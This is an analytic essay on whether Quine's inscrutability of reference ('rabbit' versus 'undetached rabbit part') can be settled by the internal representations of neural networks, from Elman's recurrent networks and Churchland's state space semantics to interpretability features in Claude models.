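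Even then, a rabbit can be defined in terms of rabbit parts. A language could have a simple word for 99 per cent rabbit parts and no word for rabbits. Its speakers could define a rabbit as the whole made up of one such part and every other such part that overlaps it, and to them the concept of a rabbit would look like the complicated one. The concept of a rabbit part looks complicated to us partly because English happens to have a short word for rabbits, so Wright needs evidence about which concept people start from.

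Evolution might provide it. The philosopher U. T. Place suggested to Calvo Garzón that animals sort things into kinds before they have any language, in order to act, and that a predator gains more from a concept of rabbits than from a concept of undetached rabbit parts. Calvo Garzón replied that a fox that chases parts making up 99 per cent of a rabbit will catch just as many rabbits as one that chases rabbits. He allowed that Place might be right about parts that make up only 1 per cent, since a fox that went after a claw and ignored the rest would go hungry. For large parts the reply is convincing, because natural selection acts on what the fox does, and both foxes do the same thing.

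### Thinking in symbols

If behaviour can't show which concept is simpler, the way the brain stores concepts might. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the view that people think in an inner language. Its symbols, which philosophers often write in capitals, combine much as words combine into sentences, and the same symbol can appear in many thoughts. On this view, someone who thinks that a rabbit is white has the symbols RABBIT and WHITE active in her head, and when she later thinks that a dog is chasing a rabbit, RABBIT is active again.

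Fodor and Pylyshyn argued mainly that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. Anyone who can think that the dog is chasing the rabbit can also think that the rabbit is chasing the dog. This is easy to explain if both thoughts consist of the same symbols arranged differently. Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted that neural networks could explain it, except as the hardware that runs a system of symbols.

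Wright's objection is strong if the language of thought theory is right. In Fodor's version of the theory, a complex symbol cannot occur in someone's head unless its component symbols occur there too. Suppose the concept of a 99 per cent rabbit part is a complex symbol made of RABBIT and several others. Then nobody can think about such parts without using RABBIT, whereas thinking about rabbits requires only RABBIT. Since the theory also says that symbols correspond to physical structures in the brain, this difference in complexity would be a physical difference that a neuroscientist could look for. Wright's preference for the simpler account would then no longer depend on the vocabulary of English.

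Calvo Garzón accepted all of this. He argued that the brain may not work that way.

### A network that predicts the next word

His example came from the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman, who wanted to know whether a network could learn grammar without being given grammatical categories. In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) trained a network to predict the next word in sentences it received one word at a time. The vocabulary consisted of eight nouns such as "boy" and "dogs", the names John and Mary, twelve verb forms such as "chase" and "chases", the word "who" and a full stop. Each word entered the network as a list of 26 numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0. Nothing in these lists showed that "boy" was related to "boys", or that either was a noun.

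The network's main middle layer had 70 units. After each word, the network copied their activations into a separate set of units, and it fed this copy back into the middle layer along with the next word. Leaving out some smaller layers, the activations after word number *t* are

*hₜ = s(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁)*

Here *xₜ* is the current word, *hₜ₋₁* is the copied activations from one word earlier, *W* and *U* are tables of connection strengths that training adjusts, and *s* maps each result to a value between 0 and 1. Since each copy depends on the one before it, the activations can carry traces of the whole sentence so far.

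Elman trained the network in four rounds, each with a new set of 10,000 sentences that it went through five times. The first round had only simple sentences, such as "Girls see boys". In the later rounds, a quarter, then half, then three quarters of the sentences had relative clauses. He added these gradually because in earlier trials the network had failed to learn when he trained it on the full mixture from the start.

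No network could get every prediction right, because several words can follow "boy". Elman therefore worked out how often each word followed a given beginning of a sentence and compared the network's output with those frequencies. The error on new sentences was 0.177, compared with 12.45 before training. A network that gave every word the same score would have had an error of at least 1.92.

Relative clauses were the hardest test. Elman's grammar had no articles and no "whom", so it produced sentences such as "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy". Both begin with a different noun and then continue with "who boys chase". To predict "chases" in the first and "chase" in the second, the network has to retain whether the first noun was singular or plural while it processes the three shared words, one of which is a plural noun that could cause an error.

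To find out how the network did this, Elman recorded the 70 activations after each word. He then used principal component analysis, which replaces the original 70 axes with new ones. The first is the direction in which the recorded activations vary most, the second is the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. On the second axis, the activations for the two sentences separated at the first noun, stayed apart throughout the identical clause and came together at the main verb. After that verb, whether the subject was singular or plural no longer affected what could follow.

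The network has no fixed pattern for "boy" because the activations after any word depend on the words before it. Elman found that the activations for nouns used as subjects lay in a different region from those for nouns used as objects. He compared the network to a combination lock. The effect of turning the dial to 7 depends on which numbers came earlier, and the open lock is the result of all the numbers even though it doesn't contain any of them.

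### From boys to rabbits

Calvo Garzón's argument applies this finding to the concept of a rabbit:

1. Wright's objection requires the concept of a 99 per cent rabbit part to contain the concept of a rabbit.
2. For one concept to contain the other, the same inner item has to occur whenever someone uses either of them.
3. In a network like Elman's, the word "rabbit" produces one pattern in "white rabbit" and a different pattern in "white 99 per cent undetached rabbit part", because different words come before it.
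4. No single item therefore occurs in both cases, so neither concept contains the other and neither is simpler.

Nobody trained a network on these phrases. The vocabulary of Elman's network did not include "rabbit", "white" or "part", and Calvo Garzón described the rabbit case as a thought experiment. He inferred what a larger network would do from how Elman's had processed sentences about boys who chase boys.

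Calvo Garzón also said that his conclusion holds only if the brain handles concepts as Elman's network does. There are reasons to doubt that it does. Elman's training method compares each output with the correct answer and sends corrections back through the layers, and Calvo Garzón acknowledged that nobody knew of a brain process that does the same. He hoped that simple networks would still capture the broad outlines of how brains work. If they do, he had a reason to doubt Wright's objection, but he had not refuted it, since the brain might turn out to use symbols.

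Calvo Garzón also had to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, because a network that could not recombine what it had learned would be a poor model of thought. He relied on a later experiment in which Elman never used "boy" as the object of a verb during training. After "the girl talks to", the network still predicted "boy" as a possible next word. "Boy" had appeared in many of the same positions as "girl", "man" and "woman", so the network's patterns for these words were similar, and what it learned about the others carried over to "boy". Calvo Garzón thought this also answered Evans, who held that anyone who can think that *a* is *F* can think that *a* is *G*, for any *G* they understand. Evans had wanted to explain this ability by a single inner state, but Elman's network seemed to recombine words without one.

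That is good evidence that a network can generalise without anyone programming symbols into it. It is harder to reconcile with step 4, because the explanation works only if the network's patterns for "boy" resemble one another across sentences, and a critic may say that whatever they share is the concept.

### Twenty-nine words in a tree

The critic can point to an earlier experiment of Elman's. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a network with 150 middle units on 10,000 sentences of two or three words, using a vocabulary of 29 words. He averaged all the patterns that each word produced and arranged the averages in a tree, joining the most similar ones first. The nouns formed one large branch and the verbs another. The noun branch divided into living and non-living things, and the living things into humans and animals.

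Averaging can produce groups like these even in an untrained network, because words of the same category tend to follow similar words. Elman's colleague Tony Plate warned him of this, and Elman checked his result by grouping all of the more than 27,000 individual patterns. No two occurrences of a word had the same pattern, but none was placed on a different word's branch.

A larger network would presumably have a "rabbit" branch, and the patterns from "white rabbit" and "white 99 per cent undetached rabbit part" would both be on it. A critic can then say that the branch is the concept of a rabbit and that both phrases use it. Calvo Garzón raised this objection to his own argument, along with a referee's similar objection that, if the second principal component carries information about context, another component might carry whatever stays the same.

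Calvo Garzón gave two answers. One was that summaries of this kind lose detail. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained networks like Elman's on strings of letters from an artificial grammar. The grammar is a set of points joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow, so that every route from the start to the end spells a string. Predicting the next letter requires only the point that the string has reached. In a network with three middle units, the patterns formed one group for each point. In a network with fifteen, many of the groups divided further according to the route taken to the point. Calvo Garzón concluded that networks with more units keep more of the context, and so fit the theory of fixed symbols less well.

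The extra detail is real, but two different patterns can still have something in common. Suppose that after "rabbit" two units have the activations (5, 1) in one phrase and (5, 3) in another. The first unit has the same activation in both. The shared part could equally be a direction that involves all the units, which nobody would notice by looking at them one at a time. Elman found signs of this sort of structure when he plotted a relative clause on two of the principal components. It followed roughly the same path as a main clause, shifted slightly to one side. So step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, because part of a pattern may stay the same even when the pattern as a whole changes with context.

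Calvo Garzón's other answer was that the "rabbit" branch has no effect on the network's predictions. On each occasion the network produces one particular pattern, and that pattern leads to the next one. On this account, the branch is a summary that a researcher draws up afterwards, like the average height of a basketball team, which doesn't affect whether a shot goes in.

This is a better answer, and it is right about averages. But each pattern extends some distance along a shared direction, and later parts of the network can respond to that distance. Elman's finding about number came from recordings alone. An intervention would show whether later parts of the network do respond. A researcher could take the activations after "boy who boys chase", move them along the second principal component to the value they have after "boys who boys chase", and see whether the network now predicts "chase".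 If it did, the component would be more than a summary of the patterns. A direction for "rabbit" would need to pass the same kind of test.

The critic also faces a problem. Elman noted that his network received only words, which a colleague jokingly compared to trying to learn a language by listening to the radio. He also replaced "man" with an invented word, "zog", and ran the new sentences through the trained network without further learning. The average pattern for "zog" took the place in the tree that "man" had held. The word was new to the network, so its place could only have come from the sentences around it. A "rabbit" branch would likewise group occurrences of the word that appear in similar sentences. That might be enough to call it a single concept, but it leaves open whether the concept is of rabbits or of their parts.

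### One direction for a concept

Calvo Garzón conceded that some networks would support Wright. If a network had one unit for each concept, the "rabbit" unit could be active in every thought about rabbits and would work much like Fodor's symbol. He set such networks aside because Elman's network represents each word with a pattern of activity across all its middle units.

Recent research on features makes this contrast less important than it seemed in 1999, because a concept held in superposition can still have a single direction. If "rabbit" has such a direction *d*, the activations after the word in any sentence are

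*h = a d + c*

where *a* is the distance along the direction and *c* is everything else, including the effects of context. The whole pattern *h* changes from one sentence to the next, just as Calvo Garzón said it would. The direction *d* stays the same, and it can do the job that he thought only a single unit or a symbol could do.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature shows why this matters for his argument. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* maintains that the feature is active in a language model's computation. If so, it is more than a researcher's summary, unlike the average of a branch. But a named feature doesn't by itself show that a model uses the same direction for a concept in every context. A sparse autoencoder describes any model in terms of fixed directions, even if the model's concepts are less stable. A model could have one direction for rabbits as pets and another for rabbits in recipes,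 and a researcher who found the first might label it "rabbit" without noticing the second.

In a fair test, the researcher would find the direction in one set of sentences, such as English sentences about pet rabbits, and try it on very different ones, such as recipes, zoology textbooks and French sentences with the word "lapin". The French sentences are especially useful because "lapin" looks nothing like "rabbit", so a direction that works for both cannot just reflect the spelling. She should also replace the English direction with the corresponding one for "horse" while the model processes a French sentence about a rabbit. The model should then continue in French as if the sentence had been about a horse.

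The result may vary between concepts, and it may be a matter of degree. A direction might work perfectly in recipes, moderately well in French and hardly at all in a sentence about a rabbit-shaped cloud. Wright's objection would then apply to some uses of a concept more than to others.

But if the direction *d* for "rabbit" passes every test, it is present both when the model processes "white rabbit" and when it processes "undetached rabbit part", and the second phrase adds directions for "undetached" and "part". Step 4 of Calvo Garzón's argument is then false for this model, because the inner state for "undetached rabbit part" contains the inner state for "rabbit". Wright can say so without relying on the vocabulary of English.

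Wright still can't conclude that *d* stands for rabbits. The rival can accept all these results and say that *d* stands for 99 per cent rabbit parts. When *d* is combined with other directions, the rival interprets the combination as a 99 per cent part of a 99 per cent rabbit part, or whatever else the phrase requires, just as the perverse translator of English did. He needs no directions beyond the ones Wright uses.

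The same reply was available against Fodor's symbols. If a simple symbol in a speaker's head becomes active whenever she says "gavagai", the rival can say that this symbol stands for rabbit parts. Calvo Garzón conceded more to Wright than he needed to, because he assumed that a concept of rabbit parts would have to be a complex symbol with RABBIT inside it. Wright could insist that no state can stand for rabbit parts unless the speaker or the model also has a separate concept of whole rabbits. But he would need another argument for that, because neither a simple symbol nor a stable direction is evidence for it, and the imaginary language in which people define rabbits in terms of their parts suggests that it isn't true.

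## Three networks compared by the geometry of their activations

The rival can relabel any single symbol or direction inside a speaker or a network. But the philosopher Paul Churchland thought a concept depends on its place among all the others. On his view, two networks can both have the concept of a rabbit without sharing any unit or direction, as long as "rabbit" has the same position relative to "cat", "white" and the other words in both.

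Churchland told Calvo Garzón that this idea might revive Wright's objection to rabbit parts. Suppose one network learns the language with the word "gavagai", another learns ordinary English, and a third learns English sentences about rabbit parts. If the "gavagai" network arranges its concepts like the ordinary English network and not like the rabbit-part network, that would seem to favour the linguist's translation.

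### A space for faces

In 1986 Churchland proposed that the brain represents things by positions in a space of activations, a theory philosophers call state space semantics. A simplified space for faces might have three axes, one of them for nose width. Each face is a point in the space, and faces that look alike are close together. Churchland thought the brain's real space for faces probably had at least twenty axes.

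Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, restated their 1992 objection. Two points can be close together only if they are in the same space, and no two brains have the same neurons with the same connections. Saying that the axes stand for the same properties in both brains assumes sameness of meaning, which the theory was meant to explain. In their example, two people have a concept of Nebraska, but only one has heard of Guadalajara. Only her space has an axis for distance from Guadalajara, and the theory has no rule for how much this matters.

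Churchland answered in 1998 that the axes were not important. A point gets its content partly from its position relative to the other points, and partly from its causal connections to stable features of the environment. Two spaces with different axes, or even different numbers of axes, could then contain the same concepts.

### A table of distances

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, found a way to measure how similar two such arrangements are. They give both networks the same inputs and record the middle-layer activations for each one. For each network, they then calculate the distance between every pair of patterns. If *aᵢₖ* is the activation of unit *k* for input *i*, the distance between the patterns for inputs *i* and *j* is

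*dᵢⱼ = √( Σₖ (aᵢₖ − aⱼₖ)² )*

With *m* inputs, each network has *m(m − 1)/2* distances. Laakso and Cottrell's measure is the correlation between the two lists, which is 1 if the distances rise and fall exactly in step and near 0 if they are unrelated. Shifting, rotating or mirroring a whole arrangement doesn't change its distances, and enlarging it doesn't change the correlation. The measure also works for networks with different numbers of units.

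For example, suppose a network with two middle units has the activations (0, 0) for red, (3, 0) for yellow, (3, 4) for green and (6, 8) for blue. A network with three middle units has (0, 0, 6), (2, 4, 10), (8, 7, 4) and (15, 13, 1) for the same colours. The two sets of activations look unrelated, but the distances do not:

| Pair | Two-unit network | Three-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| red and yellow | 3.0 | 6.0 |
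| red and green | 5.0 | 10.8 |
| red and blue | 10.0 | 20.5 |
| yellow and green | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| yellow and blue | 8.5 | 18.2 |
| green and blue | 5.0 | 9.7 |

The correlation is about 0.995. Swapping the labels for red and blue in the three-unit network would reduce it to about 0.12. Swapping red and yellow would reduce it only to 0.93, because those two colours are close together and at similar distances from blue. So the correlation can be high even when some labels are wrong, although the correct labels give the highest correlation of all 24 possible matchings.

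### Colours from light and from catalogue numbers

Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They fed the samples to the networks in four ways, which they compared to the sense organs of different species:

- as twelve light readings at different wavelengths, each a decimal between 0 and 1;
- as the same readings in binary;
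- as the same readings again, each spread over five units that respond most strongly to different values;
- as the three digits of the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627.

They trained five networks on each encoding. All had three middle units, but their random starting weights differed. Correlations were above 0.87 between networks with the same encoding and above 0.8 between networks with different encodings of the light readings.

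The inputs account for some of this agreement, because the distances between samples were already similar in the three light encodings. But the middle layers did not simply copy the inputs. In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell trained networks with one to ten middle units. Those with one or two failed to learn the task. Among the others, when the inputs were light readings, the distances in the middle layer had an average correlation of 0.93 between networks, but only 0.23 with the distances between the inputs.

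It is less clear that the networks represent the relations between colours in the same way. A network that sorts samples into five colours will tend to put samples of the same colour close together, and this alone can produce a high correlation. Suppose the five colours are equally common, samples of the same colour are at distance 0, and the distances between different colours average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Even if the two networks' distances between different colours are uncorrelated, their full tables of distances have a correlation of about 0.83. Comparing the distances between different colours separately would show whether, for example, both networks put red nearer to purple than to green.

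The networks that received catalogue numbers, with no information about light, are the most interesting for a question about reference. They could learn the task only because the list was in order of colour, with 115 reds followed by 120 yellows and so on. Such a network's pattern for red could therefore stand for red samples or for samples near the start of the list. Shuffling the list and running the network again would help to decide between these readings. The correlations between networks would not help, because catalogue networks of different sizes matched one another at 0.93, just as the light networks did, and this number is the same on either reading.

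Catalogue networks matched light networks less well. In the second experiment the correlation was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought this was probably because they had trained the networks for less time. But even a perfect match would not have shown that the catalogue networks responded to light.

Neuroscientists use similar comparisons. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, wanted to test models against brain recordings without first deciding which unit of a model corresponds to which recorded cell. Townsend (2023) extended Laakso and Cottrell's method to networks with more varied settings to evaluate Churchland's account and several others.

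Critics doubt that these comparisons reveal much about how a system works. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that wrong inferences about mechanism could explain why studies comparing primate vision with neural networks have reached contradictory results. Brown and Farivar, in *The topology of representational geometry*, object that comparing distances pair by pair misses the overall shape of a space. A complete table of distances determines the shape, apart from rotation and mirroring, but a single correlation omits most of that information. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* calls the literature "hopelessly replete with competing methods" for measuring similarity, so whether two systems match can depend on the researcher's method.

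### Four colours in a square

Laakso and Cottrell knew which sample had produced each pattern. Without that information, a researcher would have to match the patterns by their distances alone, and sometimes more than one matching fits.

Suppose two networks both arrange four colours in a square, with red at (0, 0), yellow at (4, 0), green at (4, 4) and blue at (0, 4). The sides are 4 long and the diagonals about 5.7. The researcher can match red with green, green with red, and the other two colours with themselves, and the correlation is still exactly 1. Eight of the 24 possible matchings fit perfectly, one for each way of rotating or flipping the square onto itself. The distances show which colours are opposite each other, but they don't show which point in the second network is red.

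A few labels remove the ambiguity. If the researcher knows which pattern is red in each network, only two matchings remain, and if she also knows which is yellow, only one does. Uneven arrangements, like the one in the table, may need no labels. But from these she still learns only which pattern in one network corresponds to which in the other, and a theorem shows that structure alone cannot determine what any of the patterns stand for.

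The labels that resolve the ambiguity in the square don't answer Quine's question. A researcher labels a pattern "red" because the network produced it when given a red sample. A "rabbit" label obtained in the same way is as ambiguous as pointing at a rabbit.

### White rabbits in four networks

Calvo Garzón thought that even without this problem, Churchland's method would fail to favour rabbits over rabbit parts. In his doctoral thesis he imagined a language whose speakers say "blanco gavagai" when they see a white rabbit and "blanco gato" when they see a white cat. A network like Elman's, which he called N, learns this language. Three more networks learn English versions of the same sentences, each following a different theory of what the words refer to:

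- Network A follows the linguist and learns "There is a white rabbit" and "There is a white cat."
- Network B follows Hookway's repair and learns "There is an undetached part of a white rabbit" and "There is a white cat."
- Network C follows Calvo Garzón's own theory and learns "There is a white 99% undetached rabbit part" and "There is a white 99% undetached cat part."

In a network of this kind, a sentence produces a path through the space of activations, with one point for each word. Churchland had extended his account to cover such paths, so that two networks have the same concepts if the paths in one can be rotated, shifted or mirrored to line up exactly with the corresponding paths in the other.

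Calvo Garzón accepted this test for the sake of argument and predicted the results. Network A should match N, because "white" is related to "rabbit" in the same way as to "cat", just as "blanco" is related to "gavagai" and "gato". Network B should not match, because it treats white rabbits and white cats differently. But network C should match N as well as A does, because it describes rabbits and cats in the same way. If he was right, the comparison rules out Hookway's repair but does not decide between rabbits and 99 per cent rabbit parts.

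Churchland could still appeal to the other half of his theory, the causal connections between a network and its environment. Calvo Garzón replied that these don't help, because nobody can observe a difference between cases involving a rabbit and cases involving a 99 per cent rabbit part.

### Extra bends in the path

Churchland agreed that the paths in A and C would match in outline. But he expected C's paths to have extra "kinks" and "elbows", because C would have to learn about percentages, parts and wholes, and being attached or detached. This was only a first reaction in private correspondence, and Calvo Garzón presented it as one.

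He answered that a network trained on all of English would have to learn these words anyway. The perverse translator reinterprets English words without adding any, so A and C would have the same vocabulary.

A shared vocabulary doesn't remove the extra bends, though. The sentence about the white rabbit has five words in A and eight in C, so C's path has more steps whatever the size of A's vocabulary. But then A's path doesn't match N's either, since "blanco gavagai" has only two words. Churchland could compare just the ends of the paths, but that would leave out most of the bends he hoped would distinguish C from A.

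The deeper problem is that the bends come from the long phrase English uses to describe rabbit parts, whereas the rival claims that the speakers' short word "gavagai" refers to 99 per cent rabbit parts. A fairer version of network C would learn a language with a short word for such parts, perhaps "rab". Its training data would contain "There is a white rab" wherever A's contains "There is a white rabbit". Networks like Elman's don't receive the spelling of a word, so A and C would have the same training data. With the same starting weights, they would become the same network, and there would be no extra bends for Churchland to find.

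This supports Calvo Garzón's conclusion better than his rejoinder does, but it undermines his result for network B. Speakers who fit Hookway's repair would still say "blanco gavagai" and "blanco gato", so a network that learned from their speech would match N too. The mismatch Calvo Garzón predicted comes from his English translations.

The geometry of a single network provides better evidence about Hookway's repair. A researcher could compare the change in activations from "gavagai" to "blanco gavagai" with the change from "gato" to "blanco gato". If both changes have the same direction and length, N probably handles "blanco" in one way. That would be evidence against Hookway's two rules for the word, but not against the single rule in the theory of 99 per cent parts.

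In his thesis, Calvo Garzón said he would train networks A, B and C and calculate the correlations between their paths. The abstract of his later paper on Laakso and Cottrell's technique, *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* (2003), describes a different objection and mentions no simulations of his own. Such simulations could show whether longer sentences produce more crooked paths, but not what "gavagai" refers to, because the fairer version of C would have the same paths as A.

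### Dog breeders and flight responses

Calvo Garzón's 2003 objection starts from the fact that people learn the same concept in different ways. A dog breeder and someone who has met only a few dogs may be equally good at telling dogs from other animals. Laakso and Cottrell had varied the encodings and the number of units, but they had trained every network on the same colour samples. Calvo Garzón expected networks trained on very different examples to arrange their activations differently, even if they performed the same task equally well.

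Calvo Garzón's thesis gives the example of a network that adds two numbers between 0.0 and 0.5, in steps of 0.1. There are 36 possible pairs, but the network can learn the task from five well-spread examples. If most of its examples have sums between 0.2 and 0.4, it needs many more. He expected a low correlation between a network trained on the well-spread examples and one trained on the clustered ones, but reported no measurements. If he was right, a low correlation is poor evidence that two networks' concepts have different referents, since it may only reflect differences in their training.

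Fodor and Lepore also objected, more generally, that Laakso and Cottrell had answered a different question. Fodor and Lepore had asked how people with different beliefs can have similar concepts. Laakso and Cottrell had shown how networks with different numbers of units can be in similar states, which is more like explaining how jets and diesels can both be engines. The axes of a middle layer stand for units, not for properties such as the width of a nose. The distance tables therefore compare the states that represent things, and it takes a further argument to show that similar states are also similar in what they represent.

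They took Churchland to be placing a small brain's space inside a larger one, and objected that a pattern that makes an animal flee in the small brain might have a different effect, or none, in the larger one. That objection doesn't apply to distance tables, which don't require placing one space inside another. But the objection about vehicles and contents still applies, because the catalogue networks' patterns for red had at least two possible readings even though the networks' distance tables matched closely.

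Fodor and Lepore also argued that a theory of what words are true of needs more than similarity of content. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. A rabbit and 99 per cent of a rabbit differ much less than coma and death do. Even if a correlation of 0.99 measured similarity of content directly, it would not determine which of the two "gavagai" refers to.

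### Aligning languages without a dictionary

Large language models have made Churchland's idea attractive again, because they learn mainly from text and still seem to use words sensibly. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that meaning comes largely from how a system's internal states relate to one another. Their example is a postage stamp, which could be made of glass or exist only online, so the concept depends on its connection with payment, letters and delivery.

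Bender and Koller imagined an octopus that learns to use words by listening in on two people's conversation. It could talk about coconuts but couldn't pick one out, because it had never had contact with the things the words refer to. Piantadosi and Hill reply that the octopus lacks only part of the meaning of "coconut". They treat reference as one aspect of a word's role, important for some words and not for others.

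Piantadosi and Hill cite research from 2017 that aligned the word representations of models trained on different languages without using any known word pairs, and translated between the languages effectively. A large vocabulary, like the uneven arrangement of four colours, can be irregular enough that there is one best way to match its words to another language's. Piantadosi and Hill also report that a model trained only on text can recover much of the geometry of colour, and that as language models improved, their arrangements of words came closer to those in human data.

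This is good evidence that the models respond to something shared, beyond the quirks of their training. If "rabbit" and "lapin" had unrelated positions, nobody could have translated one as the other by comparing the models. But the shared pattern could come from how people write about rabbits and cats, which the rival can explain as easily as the linguist can.

Piantadosi and Hill also suggest that the right relations between concepts let someone work out what a word refers to. This works well for telling a stamp from an envelope, since people buy stamps, not envelopes, to stick on a letter and have it delivered, but less well for telling a stamp from 99 per cent of a stamp, which people also buy and stick on letters. If the missing piece ever matters, the rival will have to reinterpret "buy" and "stick" slightly, as he did with "white".

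They also mention that a few examples linking words to the world are enough for a language model to align its structure with the world's. Two examples would be enough for colours arranged in a square, but every example of a rabbit would also include all its undetached parts, so the examples would not show whether the word refers to the rabbit or to those parts.

We can use an alignment to extend a reading of one model to another. If something else had settled that the English model's pattern for "rabbit" stands for rabbits, the match would be a good reason to say the same about the French model's pattern for "lapin". But if the rival takes the English pattern to stand for 99 per cent rabbit parts, he can read the French one the same way and still translate "lapin" as "rabbit".

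## A cat feature tested by recordings and interventions

Matching one model with another can only extend an interpretation that someone has already justified, so researchers have to interpret at least one feature another way. The obvious way is to study that feature by itself, recording what activates it, turning it up or down, and seeing which interpretations fit the results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has published a good example.

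### A smiley face with whiskers

In *Visual Features Across Modalities*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) asked whether a language model can recognise things in pictures made entirely of text. Some of the pictures were ASCII art, in which typed characters form the image, so two @ signs might be a pair of eyes. Others were in SVG, a format for drawings on web pages in which each line of code describes a shape, such as a black circle with a given centre and radius. The researchers removed any comments that would have told the model what the drawing showed.

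A sparse autoencoder produced candidate features from a middle layer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one feature is active on the @ signs of an ASCII face, on the small circles of an SVG face, and on prose about eyes in several languages, so it doesn't stand for a particular word or shape. It also depends on context. A lone @ does not activate it, and neither does a small circle that comes before the large circle for the face, because the model reads the code in order and nothing up to that point indicates a face.

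The cat feature comes from a more advanced model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, before Anthropic trained it to be an assistant. The researchers found it by looking for features active on plain sentences about cats. They then gave the model the code for a yellow smiley face and asked for a simple drawing in a similar style. Without any intervention, the model drew almost the same face, with the smile a little lower. With the cat feature turned up, it added ears, whiskers and a muzzle. Willison (2025), in a blog post also called *Visual Features Across Modalities*, describes the result as a grey circle with triangular ears and a small nose. The researchers also turned down a smile feature, and the smile became a straight mouth about halfway through and then a frown.

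These are preliminary results, and Tarng and colleagues ask readers to treat them like something a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

They call the feature "say cat" because it makes the model more likely to produce words connected with cats. The name suggests a rival reading, unrelated to Quine, in which the feature stands for the word "cat" rather than the animal. The drawing is evidence against the simplest version of that reading, since a feature that only made the model write "cat" would not add whiskers to a face.

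The same choice is harder for a "rabbit" feature that Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). When they gave the model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The researchers turned these features down and turned up a "green" feature from another poem. This affected the last word of the line, but only when they intervened at the line break. Since "bunny" would not rhyme with "grab it", the "rabbit" feature must have something to do with the word. A couplet that needed "bunny" would help show whether the feature also has something to do with the animal.

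Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels before measuring the effects of their interventions, so they could not fit the labels to the results. They still describe the labels as very rough interpretations.

### Five kinds of photograph

To test a label properly, a researcher needs inputs that might fit one reading of the label but not another. Photographs are better for this than text, because a description of a severed cat's tail contains the word "cat". Suppose an image model has a cat feature, and the researcher shows the model a hundred photographs of each of five scenes. The feature fires when its activation is above some threshold. In the table, "cat face" means anything visible with the shape of a cat's face, so a statue can have one. The numbers in the last column are invented.

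| Photograph | Cat | Undetached cat part | Cat stage | Cat face | Fur | Firings per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cat | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 98 |
| Cat behind a sofa, tail showing | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | 70 |
| Severed cat's tail | no | no | no | no | yes | 10 |
| Fox | no | no | no | no | yes | 4 |
| Stone statue of a cat | no | no | no | yes | no | 28 |

Three standard measures show how well each reading fits. Precision is the share of firings in which the reading is true of the photograph. The feature fires 210 times, and 168 of those photographs include a cat, so the precision of "cat" is 168/210, or 0.80. Recall is the share of photographs fitting the reading that make the feature fire. There are 200 photographs with a cat, so the recall is 168/200, or 0.84. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much a firing or its absence reveals about whether the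 reading is true:

*I(F; R) = Σ p(f, r) log₂ [ p(f, r) / (p(f) p(r)) ]*

Here *f* is whether the feature fires, *r* is whether the reading is true, and the sum runs over the four combinations.

| Reading | Precision | Recall | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.38 bits |
| Undetached cat part | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.38 bits |
| Cat stage | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.38 bits |
| Cat face | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.09 bits |
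| Fur | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.02 bits |

"Fur" has the best precision only because four of the five scenes include fur. Its recall is poor because the feature rarely fires on foxes or severed tails, and its mutual information is close to zero. "Cat face" scores poorly because the feature often fires when only a tail is visible.

The first three readings would have the same scores whatever numbers the last column contained, because the first three columns of the table are identical. Each measure depends only on how many photographs fall into each combination of the feature firing or not and the reading being true or false. More photographs would add rows in which those columns still agree. Film would not separate the readings either, because every frame that shows a cat also shows a stage of a cat.

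Another common score uses the location of the activity in the picture. The researcher gives the label to a second network, which outlines whatever the label describes, and compares the outlined region *A* with the region *B* where the feature is active. The score is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together, |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|. This can separate "cat" from "cat face", because the face covers a smaller region. But a cat covers exactly the same pixels as all of its undetached parts together. If the second network outlined only a paw when given the phrase "undetached cat part", that would show how the network handles an odd phrase and would not be evidence about the feature.

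### Wolves in snow

*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* mistakes a wolf classifier for a case of inscrutable reference. The classifier comes from a 2016 paper by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin. According to the essay, all the wolves in the training photographs were standing in snow.

In a table made from the training photographs alone, the columns for "wolf" and "snow" would be identical, just like those for "cat" and "undetached cat part". One photograph of a wolf on grass would make the "wolf" and "snow" columns differ. A researcher may not need a new photograph, because Ribeiro and his co-authors developed a method that estimates how much each region of a picture contributed to the classifier's answer. If the snow contributed most, the label "wolf" is wrong.

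The essay's other example is an image system that added a human arm when asked for a dumbbell, because someone was holding the dumbbell in all its training photographs. A photograph of a dumbbell on the floor would correct that error.

Mistakes like these are common in research on features. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports many features in language models whose automatic labels did not match what the features did, either when they were active or when researchers turned them up. Calling these mistakes inscrutability of reference makes them seem impossible to fix, although better tests would fix them. It also makes Quine's thesis seem easy to refute.

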